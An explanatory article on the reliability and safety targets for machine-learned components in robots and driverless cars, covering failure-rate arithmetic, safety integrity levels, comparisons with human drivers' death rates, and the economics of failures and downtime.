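# Reliability requirements for machine learning in robots and autonomous vehicles, and what is at stake economically

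## What reliability means for robots and autonomous vehicles

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time, distance or number of tasks, under stated conditions. For robots and self-driving vehicles, it has become largely a question about machine learning, because these machines increasingly depend on software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such software makes errors at some rate, and when it controls a car or a robot arm, an error can injure someone, stop a production line or take a whole fleet off the road. The required error rate, and the means of verifying it, affect both whether the machines are safe to use and whether they pay for themselves.

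The machines in question are driverless cars and trucks, industrial arms that weld, pick and pack, humanoids (robots with legs, arms and roughly human proportions, meant for places built for people), drones, and some larger aircraft. Industrial arms worked for decades without machine learning. An engineer programmed a path, the arm repeated it, and the factory made sure each part arrived in exactly the same spot. Machine learning is used where nobody can control the surroundings this closely, such as a bin of jumbled parts, a street with cyclists, or a kitchen.

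### Where the learned component sits

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, describes how these robots operate as a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings. Models use the measurements to estimate what is where, and select an action. A controller converts the action into commands, and the motors carry them out. The sensors then measure what has changed, and the loop repeats.

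A learned component is any part of this loop whose behaviour comes from training. In a car, a neural network (a program with millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training) might find pedestrians in camera images while hand-written code chooses the speed. In a robot, one learned policy can handle nearly every step from sensor readings to movements. The largest of these policies, vision-language-action models, take camera images and a verbal instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output the robot's movements.

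A trained model will almost certainly make some errors. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, training rarely eliminates mistakes even on the training examples, and eliminating them would not guarantee correct results on new images after deployment. A learned model cannot be trusted on inputs unlike its training data, and existing methods have trouble identifying such inputs. Engineers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use a distribution shift.

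The committee compares an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards envisage for critical subsystems. The two rates use different units, since ImageNet counts errors per image and safety standards often count failures per hour. A car's camera takes many pictures of a pedestrian before a misreading matters. If errors were independent, a network with a 5% error rate would miss the pedestrian in ten pictures in a row only about once in ten trillion tries. But successive pictures show the same person in the same light, so a network that misses one will probably miss the next. The committee's conclusion that statistical learning alone essentially cannot reach the required reliability therefore holds despite the difference in units.

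Plenty of software is useful with an error rate of a few percent because a person fixes its mistakes, for example by correcting a draft translation before sending it. Nobody checks each of a robot's movements beforehand, and paying someone to do so would cancel much of the saving from the robot. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt can break things or leave the robot in a situation its plan did not cover. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation by Agia (2026), describes failures in deployment as costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible. A robot that does one task a minute around the clock does 1,440 a day, so a mishap with odds of one in a thousand per task would happen more than once a day on average.

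### Failure rate, MTBF and availability

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines reliability in two ways in its online vocabulary, Electropedia. The entry *reliability* (2015) defines it as the ability to perform as required for a given interval under given conditions. A second entry, *reliability* as a measure, defines it as the probability of performing that way. The interval can be a length of time, a distance or a number of operating cycles, which is why figures for cars often come per mile and figures for robots per task.

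A reliability figure also needs a definition of failure. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves that definition to the engineer and the customer. For a driverless car, they could count only crashes, or every time the car stops and waits for help. These definitions give very different but equally correct reliability figures for the same car.

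The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or task. NIST reserves the term for items that are not repaired, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for repairable systems. IEEE's *Mean Time Between Failures (mtbf)* follows the common practice of using "failure rate" for both. Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the average operating time between failures. If the failure rate is a constant λ, the MTBF is 1/λ.

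A constant rate also gives a simple formula for reliability. In each short stretch of time the same fraction of the machines still running fails, so the number of survivors shrinks exponentially, like a radioactive sample:

R(t) = exp(−λt)

Here R(t) is the probability that a machine runs for a time t without failing. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, λ is 0.001 per hour, and the chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure is exp(−0.008), or 99.2%. Half of such machines fail within 693 hours, and 63% fail before reaching the 1,000-hour mean.

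NIST's *Exponential* recommends assuming a constant failure rate for the long flat stretch of the "bathtub curve", the typical plot of failure rate against age. The rate starts high because of manufacturing defects and falls over some weeks or months. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's life and climbs again as parts wear out. The constant-rate formula is wrong during the early fall and the late climb.

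Learned software does not wear out, but its failure rate depends on what is in front of the sensors and can jump with the first snow, a new type of packaging or a software update. Assuming a constant rate is reasonable only while the software and the mix of conditions stay about the same. NIST suggests handling any changing rate by treating it as constant within each week or month and joining the pieces together. This method describes past failures well enough, but it does not predict how the next update will affect the rate.

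Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a machine can work. It depends on repair as well as failure, as Electropedia's *availability* makes explicit. If the failure and repair rates are steady, availability equals the MTBF divided by the sum of the MTBF and the average repair time. Suppose a robot fails once every 100 minutes of running. If a worker nearby restarts it in five minutes, its availability is 100/105, or about 95%. If it has to wait an hour for a technician, its availability drops to 100/160, or 62.5%, even though the failure rate is the same.

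### What a percentage means on a factory floor

Robot researchers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts at a task that the robot completes. Success rates make robots seem more reliable than they are, which is easiest to see by converting the rates to failures per shift. A robot that does one task a minute for eight hours attempts 480 tasks, if we ignore the time lost to each failure.

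| Success rate per task | Expected failures per shift | Average running time between failures | Chance of a shift with no failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 24 | 20 minutes | practically none |
| 99% | 4.8 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.48 | about 17 hours | 62% |
| 99.99% | 0.048 | about 167 hours | 95% |

At 99% reliability, someone has to deal with about five failures per shift. At 99.99%, there is about one failure every 21 shifts, or roughly one a month on a line that runs one shift per working day. Whether five failures per shift is tolerable depends on how much each one disrupts work. If a worker can nudge a dropped part back into place in ten seconds, hardly anyone will mind. If each failure jams the line for twenty minutes, the line loses 96 minutes, a fifth of the shift.

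Failures increase with the number of machines, just as they do with the number of tasks. A hundred robots, each 99.99% reliable, together produce 4.8 failures per shift, as many as a single robot that is 99% reliable.

### Success over many steps

Most useful jobs consist of several steps, all of which have to work. NIST multiplies the reliabilities of independent parts that must all function, and the same arithmetic applies to independent steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), and a hundred-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. This matches the earlier 37% because, at one expected failure per hundred steps, a hundred steps is one average interval between failures. To finish a hundred-step job 99% of the time, a robot needs to succeed about 99.99% of the time on each step.

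NASA's formula sheet *Inherent Availability and Reliability with Constant Failure and Repair Rates* gives a hardware counterpart to the rule. A series of N identical elements, each with failure rate λ, survives for a time t with probability exp(−Nλt). Doubling the number of parts that must all work has the same effect as doubling the failure rate of each.

But the assumption of independence often fails for robots. Agia points out that behaviours that work reliably alone can fail in sequence because of dependencies that nobody modelled. A robot may pass its grasping test by holding a mug firmly, but hold it by the handle that it then needs to hang on a hook. In such cases, the true success rate is lower than the product of the separately measured rates. Dependence can also raise the overall success rate. If failures cluster, for example on days with bad light, more runs avoid failure entirely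 than the product predicts, though performance is worse on the bad days.

Recovering from errors can make a robot much more likely to finish a long job. Suppose each step of a hundred-step job succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The robot then completes the whole job about 37% of the time. If it can detect a failure, such as a missed grasp, and retrying fixes nine out of ten failed steps, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole job about 90% of the time, even though the robot's first attempts are no better.

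### Reliability is not safety

The National Academies, adapting an international guide for standards writers, define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is considered safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates for that use. The definition does not include reliability, and a system can easily be safe without being reliable, or the reverse.

Reliability is different from safety. Suppose a packing arm sits behind a light curtain, a row of beams that halts the arm when anything crosses them, and the beams are so sensitive that floating dust stops the arm twenty times a day. The arm is safe but unreliable. A second arm swings through the same arc every six seconds for years, but the arc crosses a walkway at head height. Making this arm more reliable would not protect the people who use the walkway.

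Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed. Its software was designed to shut off the descent engines on a signal from the landing legs. The legs set off that signal as they unfolded, so the software shut off the engines while the probe was still above the ground. No component had failed, and more reliable components would not have prevented the crash, because the fault was in the design of the whole system.

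Reliability is unnecessary for safety only where the machine has a safe way to stop. An arm bolted to the floor has one, so it can be safe even with unreliable parts. A drone can't switch off in flight, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. Such machines are safe only if a few of their functions are reliable. Leveson notes that safety and reliability can conflict even where a safe stop exists, because a designer has to choose between stopping safely and continuing the job at greater risk. Suppressing stops to avoid the cost of needless ones adds danger.

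The word "failure" is harder to apply to learned components. For Leveson, a component fails when it does not meet its requirements, so brakes that a driver applies too late have not failed. But nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is a large part of the reason for using learning. Whether a network that overlooks a person in an odd costume has failed is therefore partly a matter of definition, though the car may hit the person either way.

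### Operating domain, safe fallback state and intervention

For vehicles, the "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability are called the operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses the term for the conditions in which a driving system's designers intend it to work, including places, times of day, weather and traffic. The shorter term "operating domain" also covers robots. A standard vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system that drives only in slow traffic on motorways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. A narrower domain makes a given level of reliability easier to reach but limits what the machine can do.

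The machine also has to cope with leaving its domain. Under the guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers should show that the vehicle drives safely inside its domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then either hands control to a human driver or reaches a "minimum risk condition". If they don't have enough evidence, they may have to restrict the domain further. The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

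Learned components have difficulty meeting the requirement to detect conditions they can't handle. Designers describe the operating domain in words, such as "daylight" or "dry road", but the conditions in which a network works well depend on its training data, and nobody has specified the limits of those conditions. A car on a dry road at noon can be well within its written domain and still encounter something unlike anything in the training data.

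A safe fallback state is a condition, such as standing still or pulling over, that a system enters when it cannot continue safely. York calls this a "minimum risk condition", while an amendment to draft UN vehicle rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, uses "mitigated risk condition". The UN term is more accurate because a car stopped in a traffic lane is still a hazard to traffic approaching from behind.

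A machine that has stopped usually needs a person's help. An intervention is any time a person must correct, reset or advise a machine, on site or remotely. The number of interventions is a convenient measure of how much a machine depends on people, but it also partly reflects how the operator has set the machine up. A machine set cautiously, so that it requests help at every doubtful junction, will have many interventions and perhaps few accidents. Gao and colleagues warn that cutting interventions may save money, but withholding help that the machine needs can make it less safe or leave the task unfinished. A lower intervention rate is therefore an improvement only if the rate of harmful failures has not risen.

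## How safety targets are set

Engineers decide how often a machine may fail dangerously based on the harm it could do. They list the ways it could hurt someone, judge how bad and how likely each one is, and use this to set a maximum failure rate for the safeguard that prevents it. According to the National Academies, engineers usually do a hazard analysis and a risk assessment, choose safeguards, write a safety requirement for each one, and then design and test against those requirements.

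### From a hazard to a failure rate

When a robot arm loads parts beside a worker who reaches into its area every few minutes, the hazard is that the arm strikes the worker. A laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes close. This stop is a safety function, which means it exists to keep risk acceptable. Under ISO 13849, the international standard for safety-related machine controls, engineers choose the "performance level" the stop must meet, from a to e, where e is the strictest. They consider whether the injury would be slight or serious (usually permanent), whether the danger arises seldom or often, and whether people could usually avoid it. A heavy arm causes serious injuries and this worker is often exposed, so the stop needs level d if the arm is slow enough to dodge and level e if it is not.

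Those letters already contain a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. Engineers can also state that judgement as a number and calculate the target from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the factory accepts a one in 100,000 chance per year that the arm kills this worker. Over 2,000 working hours a year, that is five in a billion per hour. Suppose also that only one in 50 dangerous failures of the stop would kill the worker, who is usually out of the arm's path or steps back in time. The stop may then fail dangerously at most 250 times per billion hours, or once in four million hours.

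The scanner, the controller and the switch that cuts the motor's power have to share this allowance, perhaps 100, 50 and 100 respectively. If the arm could kill the worker in three other ways, the combined risk must still stay within one in 100,000, so the allowance for the stop shrinks. Part 5 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the general standard known as IEC 61508, illustrates both charts and calculations of this kind without prescribing either, because the choice depends on the industry and the circumstances.

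For safeguards that seldom have to act, the chance of failing when needed matters more than the number of failures per hour. Engineers can calculate the permitted chance from the tolerable accident rate and the rate of demands on the safeguard, according to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* If an emergency brake has to act once in ten years, and one accident in 20,000 years is tolerable, the brake may fail once in 2,000 demands. Most safeguards in chemical plants and similar industries work this way, according to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). But a factory scanner may stop a robot arm many times a day, and a car's steering works continuously, so the limit for robots and cars is usually a rate per hour.

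ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, uses the same three judgements and calls them severity, exposure and controllability. A fault that makes a car swerve at motorway speed could kill people, cars often travel at that speed, and few drivers could correct the swerve in time. That combination gives the highest of four grades, automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D. Lowering any one of the three judgements by a step lowers the grade to C.

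Controllability is the chance that the driver or someone else nearby avoids the harm. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so a fault that gets a low grade in an ordinary car because the driver would brake may need a higher grade in a robotaxi.

### The numerical classes

The table shows the limits the standards set for each class, in dangerous failures per hour. The last column converts them to failures per billion hours, which electronics engineers call FIT, for "failures in time".

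| Standard | Class | Limit per hour | Per billion hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508, frequent or continuous use | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |
| ISO 13849, machine controls | Level a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| | Level b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 to 10,000 |
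| | Level c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| | Level d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| | Level e | below 10⁻⁷ | below 100 |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | ASIL B and C | below 10⁻⁷ | below 100 |
| | ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | below 10 |
| Aviation guidance | Catastrophic failure condition | about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour | about 1 or less |

SIL stands for safety integrity level. The imaginary arm's 250 failures per billion hours would fall in SIL 2 and in level d. IEC 61508 rates safeguards that seldom act on a separate scale, by their average probability of failure on demand. SIL 1 covers probabilities from one in 10 to one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which covers one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. The emergency brake that may fail once in 2,000 demands therefore needs SIL 3. ISO 26262 has no figure for ASIL A, and its figure for ASIL B is only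 a recommendation.

Even these low rates lead to dangerous failures when a product sells in large numbers. A million cars that each run for 8,000 hours accumulate eight billion hours, so a function exactly at the ASIL D limit would fail dangerously about 80 times in that fleet. The limit applies separately to each "safety goal", such as preventing unwanted steering or loss of braking, so a car has several such allowances.

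The aviation target of one in a billion per flight hour came from dividing an overall accident objective among possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from the proposition that aircraft systems cause 10% of accidents, which worked out at four accidents per 10 million hours. The objective for all systems together was stricter, at less than one accident per 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the objective equally among them gives one in a billion per flight hour for each. Both the 10% and the 100 are round numbers, so the target is less exact than people sometimes take it to be.

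Under the US regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Guidance in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* averages its probability over all the hours that all airplanes of a type will fly. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, a condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour has about a one in ten chance of ever occurring. The guidance also requires designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however low the calculated probability, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. Several failures count as one unless designers can show that they are independent.

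### Why learned components fit the standards badly

All the rates in the table are for random hardware faults, such as a burnt-out transistor or a broken wire. Manufacturers know roughly how often these happen, and engineers can add up the rates of the parts. A design fault is different because every copy of the product has it from the first day, and it causes problems whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, notes that reliability calculations cannot always include such "systematic" faults. IEC 61508 addresses them through requirements for the developers' work, including their competence, documentation, programming methods and tests. These requirements become stricter at higher levels. The FAA takes the same approach, which it calls "development assurance".

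A SIL 3 rating for a safety controller means that the calculated failure rate of its hardware falls within the SIL 3 range and that its programmers followed the process for SIL 3. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has measured the software failing fewer than 100 times per billion hours.

Engineers once had similar doubts about ordinary software. When programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many specialists preferred hardwired relays for safety. According to Lundteigen, they thought software was harder to understand and verify, could hide faults for a long time, and was too easy to change. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, grew out of the effort to make such controllers acceptable. Its remedy depends on having a specification, so that a reviewer can compare a line of code with the requirement it is supposed to meet.

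Nobody can do this with the millions of numbers in a neural network. The National Academies point out that a learned component's training data serve as its specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. Mathematical methods of proving software correct do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning.

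A learned component makes errors at a measurable rate, but that rate doesn't belong in the hardware calculation. A hardware failure rate describes parts that break at different times in different machines, whereas the same network, given the same image, makes the same mistake in every car that runs it. The network's error rate also changes with the conditions in which it operates.

A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers risks that arise when a system working as designed meets a situation it cannot handle. Most dangerous errors by learned components are of this kind. The standard sets no general target failure rate, so developers have to derive their own from the harm they are willing to accept.

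### From road deaths to errors per image

The obvious starting point for a driverless car's safety target is the death rate when humans drive. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, gives the US rate for 2013 as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, the speed the study assumes for a test fleet, a car takes four million hours to cover that distance, so the rate is about 270 deaths per billion hours.

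Now suppose that the car's perception system makes ten independent decisions a second, and that every wrong decision kills someone. There are 36,000 decisions in an hour, so each may go wrong with a probability of about 8 in a trillion:

2.7 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻¹²

More recent data hardly change the result. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives an estimated rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. At the same speed of 25 miles per hour, that is about 2.6 deaths per ten million hours, or 7 in a trillion per decision. The assumed speed matters more, because the same rate per mile gives twice as many deaths per hour at 50 miles per hour.

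Both assumptions behind the permitted error rate of 8 in a trillion per image are wrong. Most errors hurt nobody. A network can misclassify a lamp post as a tree, or fail to detect a parked car for a tenth of a second, without affecting the vehicle's path. If only one error in a million were fatal, the permitted rate would rise to 8 in a million.

Successive decisions are also not independent, because consecutive images are nearly identical. Suppose two networks each process ten images a second and get 99.9% of them right, so that each makes 36 errors an hour. If the first network's errors are scattered, an object disappears for only a tenth of a second at a time, and software that tracks objects over time can easily fill the gap. If the second network makes all 36 errors in a row, the car travels for 3.6 seconds, or about 40 metres at 25 miles per hour, without detecting a cyclist ahead.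 The second network is far more dangerous, although both have the same accuracy per image.

Accuracy per image is therefore a poor safety target, at 99.9% or any other level. A better target limits how often a car misperceives something important for long enough to cause a crash. If one such episode in 1,000 led to a death, a car could have one every 3,700 hours and still match the death rate of human drivers, provided that nothing else about the car killed anyone. If perception errors may cause only a tenth of the deaths allowed at that rate, the limit becomes one episode every 37,000 hours. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real figure for each kind of error, speed and road, which is difficult.

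### Which human driver?

The death rate for human driving also varies by year and state. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts it at 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. A car that matched the average driver in 2021 would have been 25% worse than average in 2025. State estimates for the first quarter of 2026 ranged from 0.38 in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi.

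The fatality rate also depends on which organisation calculates it. For the first half of 2026, *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the non-profit National Safety Council (NSC), gives a rate of 1.12, while NHTSA gives 1.02. The NSC includes deaths up to a year after the crash and deaths off public roads, whereas NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of crashes on public roads.

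Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that a fair comparison has to match the roads, weather and vehicles. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate of the safest. The national average includes snow, country roads and twelve-year-old cars, so comparing it with a new robotaxi on dry city streets favors the robotaxi.

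Even if these corrections are possible, people still disagree about how good the human driver in the comparison should be. A German government ethics commission argued in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, a condition now known as a positive risk balance. This makes the average driver the minimum standard. But the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car with the average crash rate is, statistically, "somewhere between drunk and sober" (Goodall, 2021, *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*).

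Goodall estimated the crash rate for a better driver from a study that recorded more than 3,500 Americans driving. Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving made up about 19% of the sampled driving but only 12% of the crashes. From this, Goodall calculated that such a "model" driver would have 13.5 crashes per million miles, a third fewer than the 20.2 for all driving. Almost all of the difference came from attention, and the rate for all sober drivers was still 20.1.

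The reduction for deaths is probably larger, because the study counted even low-speed bumps that did no damage, and alcohol plays a much bigger part in fatal crashes. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%.

The UN's rules for automated vehicles use a "competent and careful" driver as the standard, which is closer to Goodall's model driver than to the average driver. This standard can be applied to a single crash by asking whether a careful driver would have avoided it, whereas an average is a statistic about millions of trips. Koopman and Widen want both tests. They imagine cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, but with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. These cars would do very well on the statistical test even though a person who drove that way would be negligent.

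Others want driverless cars to be several times safer than human drivers. Goodall reviews a survey in which Liu and colleagues asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, which death rates were acceptable. Some judged rates for human drivers and others for automated cars. The rate that half of each group accepted was 86% lower for automated cars. Liu and colleagues concluded that people would tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

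The table converts these safety targets to rates, using NHTSA's figure of 1.02 as the average and assuming that Goodall's reduction of a third also applies to deaths.

| Bar | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per billion hours at 25 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average US driver | 1.02 | 255 |
| 10% better than average | 0.92 | 230 |
| Model driver | 0.68 | 170 |
| Five times better | 0.20 | 51 |
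| 100 times better | 0.01 | 2.6 |

The evidence for the last row is weak. Liu and colleagues gave respondents US crash and death rates that were about a quarter of those NHTSA reports, and attitudes in Tianjin may not hold in other countries. Respondents also wanted human drivers to be much safer than they are, so part of their answer reflects a dislike of road deaths in general.

Nees surveyed 504 people and avoided tiny numbers by asking how an automated car should rank among human drivers on safety. The typical respondent wanted it about nine percentile points above their own rank. But 81% of respondents believed they drove more safely than the median driver, and most wanted a car in the 95th to 99th percentile. Goodall notes that many people never crash, so a car might have to be perfect to reach the 99th percentile. The surveys show fairly consistently that people want more safety from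 a machine than from the average driver, but they are much less informative about how much more.

### The case for early deployment, and its critics

A strict safety target does harm if people keep dying in ordinary crashes while developers work towards it. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) tried to measure this harm by comparing a policy of allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The inputs to their model, documented in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), include how fast the cars spread, how they affect the amount of travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them.

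RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares early and late introduction in 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. In one example, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 instead, they reach 80% of miles in 30 years rather than 40, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

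The early cars' small advantage contributes little to this gap. In both futures the cars become nearly perfect at about the same time, 2035 in one and by 2040 in the other. What differs is how many of them are on the road by then, because the early policy gives them a head start of 20 years. The argument therefore depends on two assumptions. Large-scale use has to make the cars better quickly, and a strict standard has to delay them for a long time. If developers could reach 90% with test fleets and simulation by 2030, say, waiting would cost far less. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, at the time. RAND states that neither the spouse nor the companies had any influence on the work.)

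Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but it puts pedestrians in more danger, and they gain nothing from the safer cabin. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, which would rule this vehicle out. The same objection applies between generations if today's road users accept extra danger so that the cars can improve, because the benefit goes to people in the future. This second objection does not apply to Kalra and Groves's policy as long as the first cars really are 10% safer, but it does apply to a developer that releases cars early only in the hope that they will improve.

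Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". Suppose a carmaker adds automatic emergency braking, which makes the car safer, and then a computer driver, which makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car may still be safer than the average older car without such braking, although it would be safer still with the computer driver switched off. They cite an analysis of a driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustments, even though their cars were said to be much safer than the US average. A comparison with the same car under human control would reveal the added risk.

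The 10% bar is also hard to apply. The margin is about as large as the gap between NHTSA's and the National Safety Council's death rates for the same six months, and much smaller than the differences between states or types of road. Proving that a car has reached the bar would take an enormous number of miles. In practice, regulators who adopted this rule would be allowing cars that are probably near the human average, with a real chance that they are worse. Requiring cars to be several times safer leaves more room for error in the comparison.

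The number of lives saved in the model also depends on the public continuing to accept the cars after a fatal crash. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe vehicle, could stop the industry and lead to "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". If an early crash led to a 20-year ban, the permissive policy would lose most of its advantage over the cautious one. Koopman and Widen think that relying heavily on a promised net reduction in deaths makes such a loss of trust more likely, especially when a reasonable design change could have prevented a pattern of crashes.

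They also warn that driverless cars could crash in clusters. When every car in a fleet runs the same driving software, one defective update could cause several severe crashes before the operator withdraws it. Kalra's own view was that the right bar is probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

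## How operating costs set a reliability target

A robot that never hurts anyone can still fail too often to be worth buying. When it fails, somebody has to pick up what it dropped, restart it and make up the lost production, which reduces the money the robot saves. How reliable it has to be depends on how much it saves per task and how much each failure costs.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a robot has a running cost of r per task, which covers power, routine maintenance and a share of its purchase price. If p is its success rate and F is the average cost of a failure, then

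cost per task = r + (1 − p) × F

If a worker does the same task at a cost of w, the robot is cheaper whenever

1 − p < (w − r) ÷ F

The share of tasks that fail has to be smaller than the saving per task divided by the cost of a failure. For example, if a worker costs $0.50 per task and the robot $0.30, the saving is $0.20. If a failure costs $10, perhaps because the robot breaks what it is holding, the robot needs a success rate above 98%. If a failure stops a line and costs $1,000, it needs a rate above 99.98%. The table gives more examples for the same saving, with 480 tasks in a shift.

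| Cost of a failure | Break-even success rate | Failures per shift at break-even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 | 60% | 192 |
| $4 | 95% | 24 |
| $10 | 98% | 9.6 |
| $100 | 99.8% | about 1 |
| $1,000 | 99.98% | about 1 in 10 shifts |

If each failure costs $10, a robot that succeeds 98% of the time breaks even, because it saves $96 per shift in running costs and loses $96 to failures. At 99% the owner keeps $48 per shift, and at 99.9% about $91, so the improvement from 99% to 99.9% is worth $43 per shift. If each failure costs only $0.50, the same improvement is worth about $2, and few companies would pay an engineer to make it.

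Workers make mistakes too, which loosens the requirement a little. If a worker fails in 0.5% of tasks and each failure also costs $10, the robot's allowable failure rate rises from 2% to 2.5%.

Because F is an average, a few expensive failures can account for most of it. Suppose 99 failures in 100 are dropped parts that cost $1 each, and the other is a jam that costs $1,000. The average failure then costs about $11, and jams account for $10 of that. Halving the number of drops would nearly halve the failure rate but barely reduce the total cost of failures. A buyer therefore needs to know what kinds of failures the robot has as well as how many.

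### Stations in a line

Failures cost most where one machine's stop halts many others. Suppose a line has twenty stations that pass parts directly to each other, so that a stop at any station stops them all. If each station is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole line runs only 82% of the time (0.99 to the twentieth power). At 99.99% per station, it runs 99.8% of the time. (The multiplication slightly exaggerates the first loss, because a station that is waiting for another usually can't break down. Allowing for this gives 83%.)

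These availabilities require very high success rates. If a robot does one task a minute, succeeds 99.9% of the time and takes five minutes to restart after a failure, it is available about 99.5% of the time. A line of twenty such robots runs about 90% of the time. For 99.99% availability, each robot could fail only once in 50,000 tasks, or about once in 100 shifts. If a restart took only 30 seconds, one failure in 5,000 tasks would be enough.

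Factories also protect lines by storing parts between stations. A station with ten minutes' worth of parts in front of it can keep working through a five-minute stop upstream. If the stores are large enough, the line's output approaches that of its worst station, which is 99% in the first example. But stores take up floor space and cost money, particularly when the parts are car bodies.

### What an hour of downtime costs

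Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* puts the cost of an hour of unplanned downtime at $2.3 million in a large car plant and $36,000 in consumer goods. The figures come from 181 online interviews that Siemens carried out between 2019 and 2023 with maintenance, engineering and IT staff at large companies in four industries. Siemens has an interest in high numbers because it sells software that predicts breakdowns, which the report advertises.

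Siemens' definition of the cost also raises the figure because it includes the revenue from goods the plant should have made, along with idle wages, emergency parts and penalties for late delivery. But a plant can recover most of that revenue by building the missing cars on overtime, and it doesn't use steel on cars it never builds. The report also gives two different yearly costs for a large car plant, $695 million in one place and nearly $750 million in another.

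Surveys by ABB, which sells motors and drives, give different figures. In 2023, ABB put the typical cost of unplanned downtime at $125,000 an hour, based on a survey of 3,215 maintenance managers, according to Magazine Industry USA's *The cost of unplanned downtime due to inefficient maintenance practices*. In ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour*, which also urges companies to modernise their motors and drives, 83% of respondents put the cost at $10,000 an hour or more. The Magazine Industry USA article also repeats a popular figure of $260,000 an hour. Reliamag's *The Real Cost of Unplanned Downtime in Manufacturing (2026 Data)* traces this figure to a 2016 study of business IT systems, so it is not evidence about production lines.

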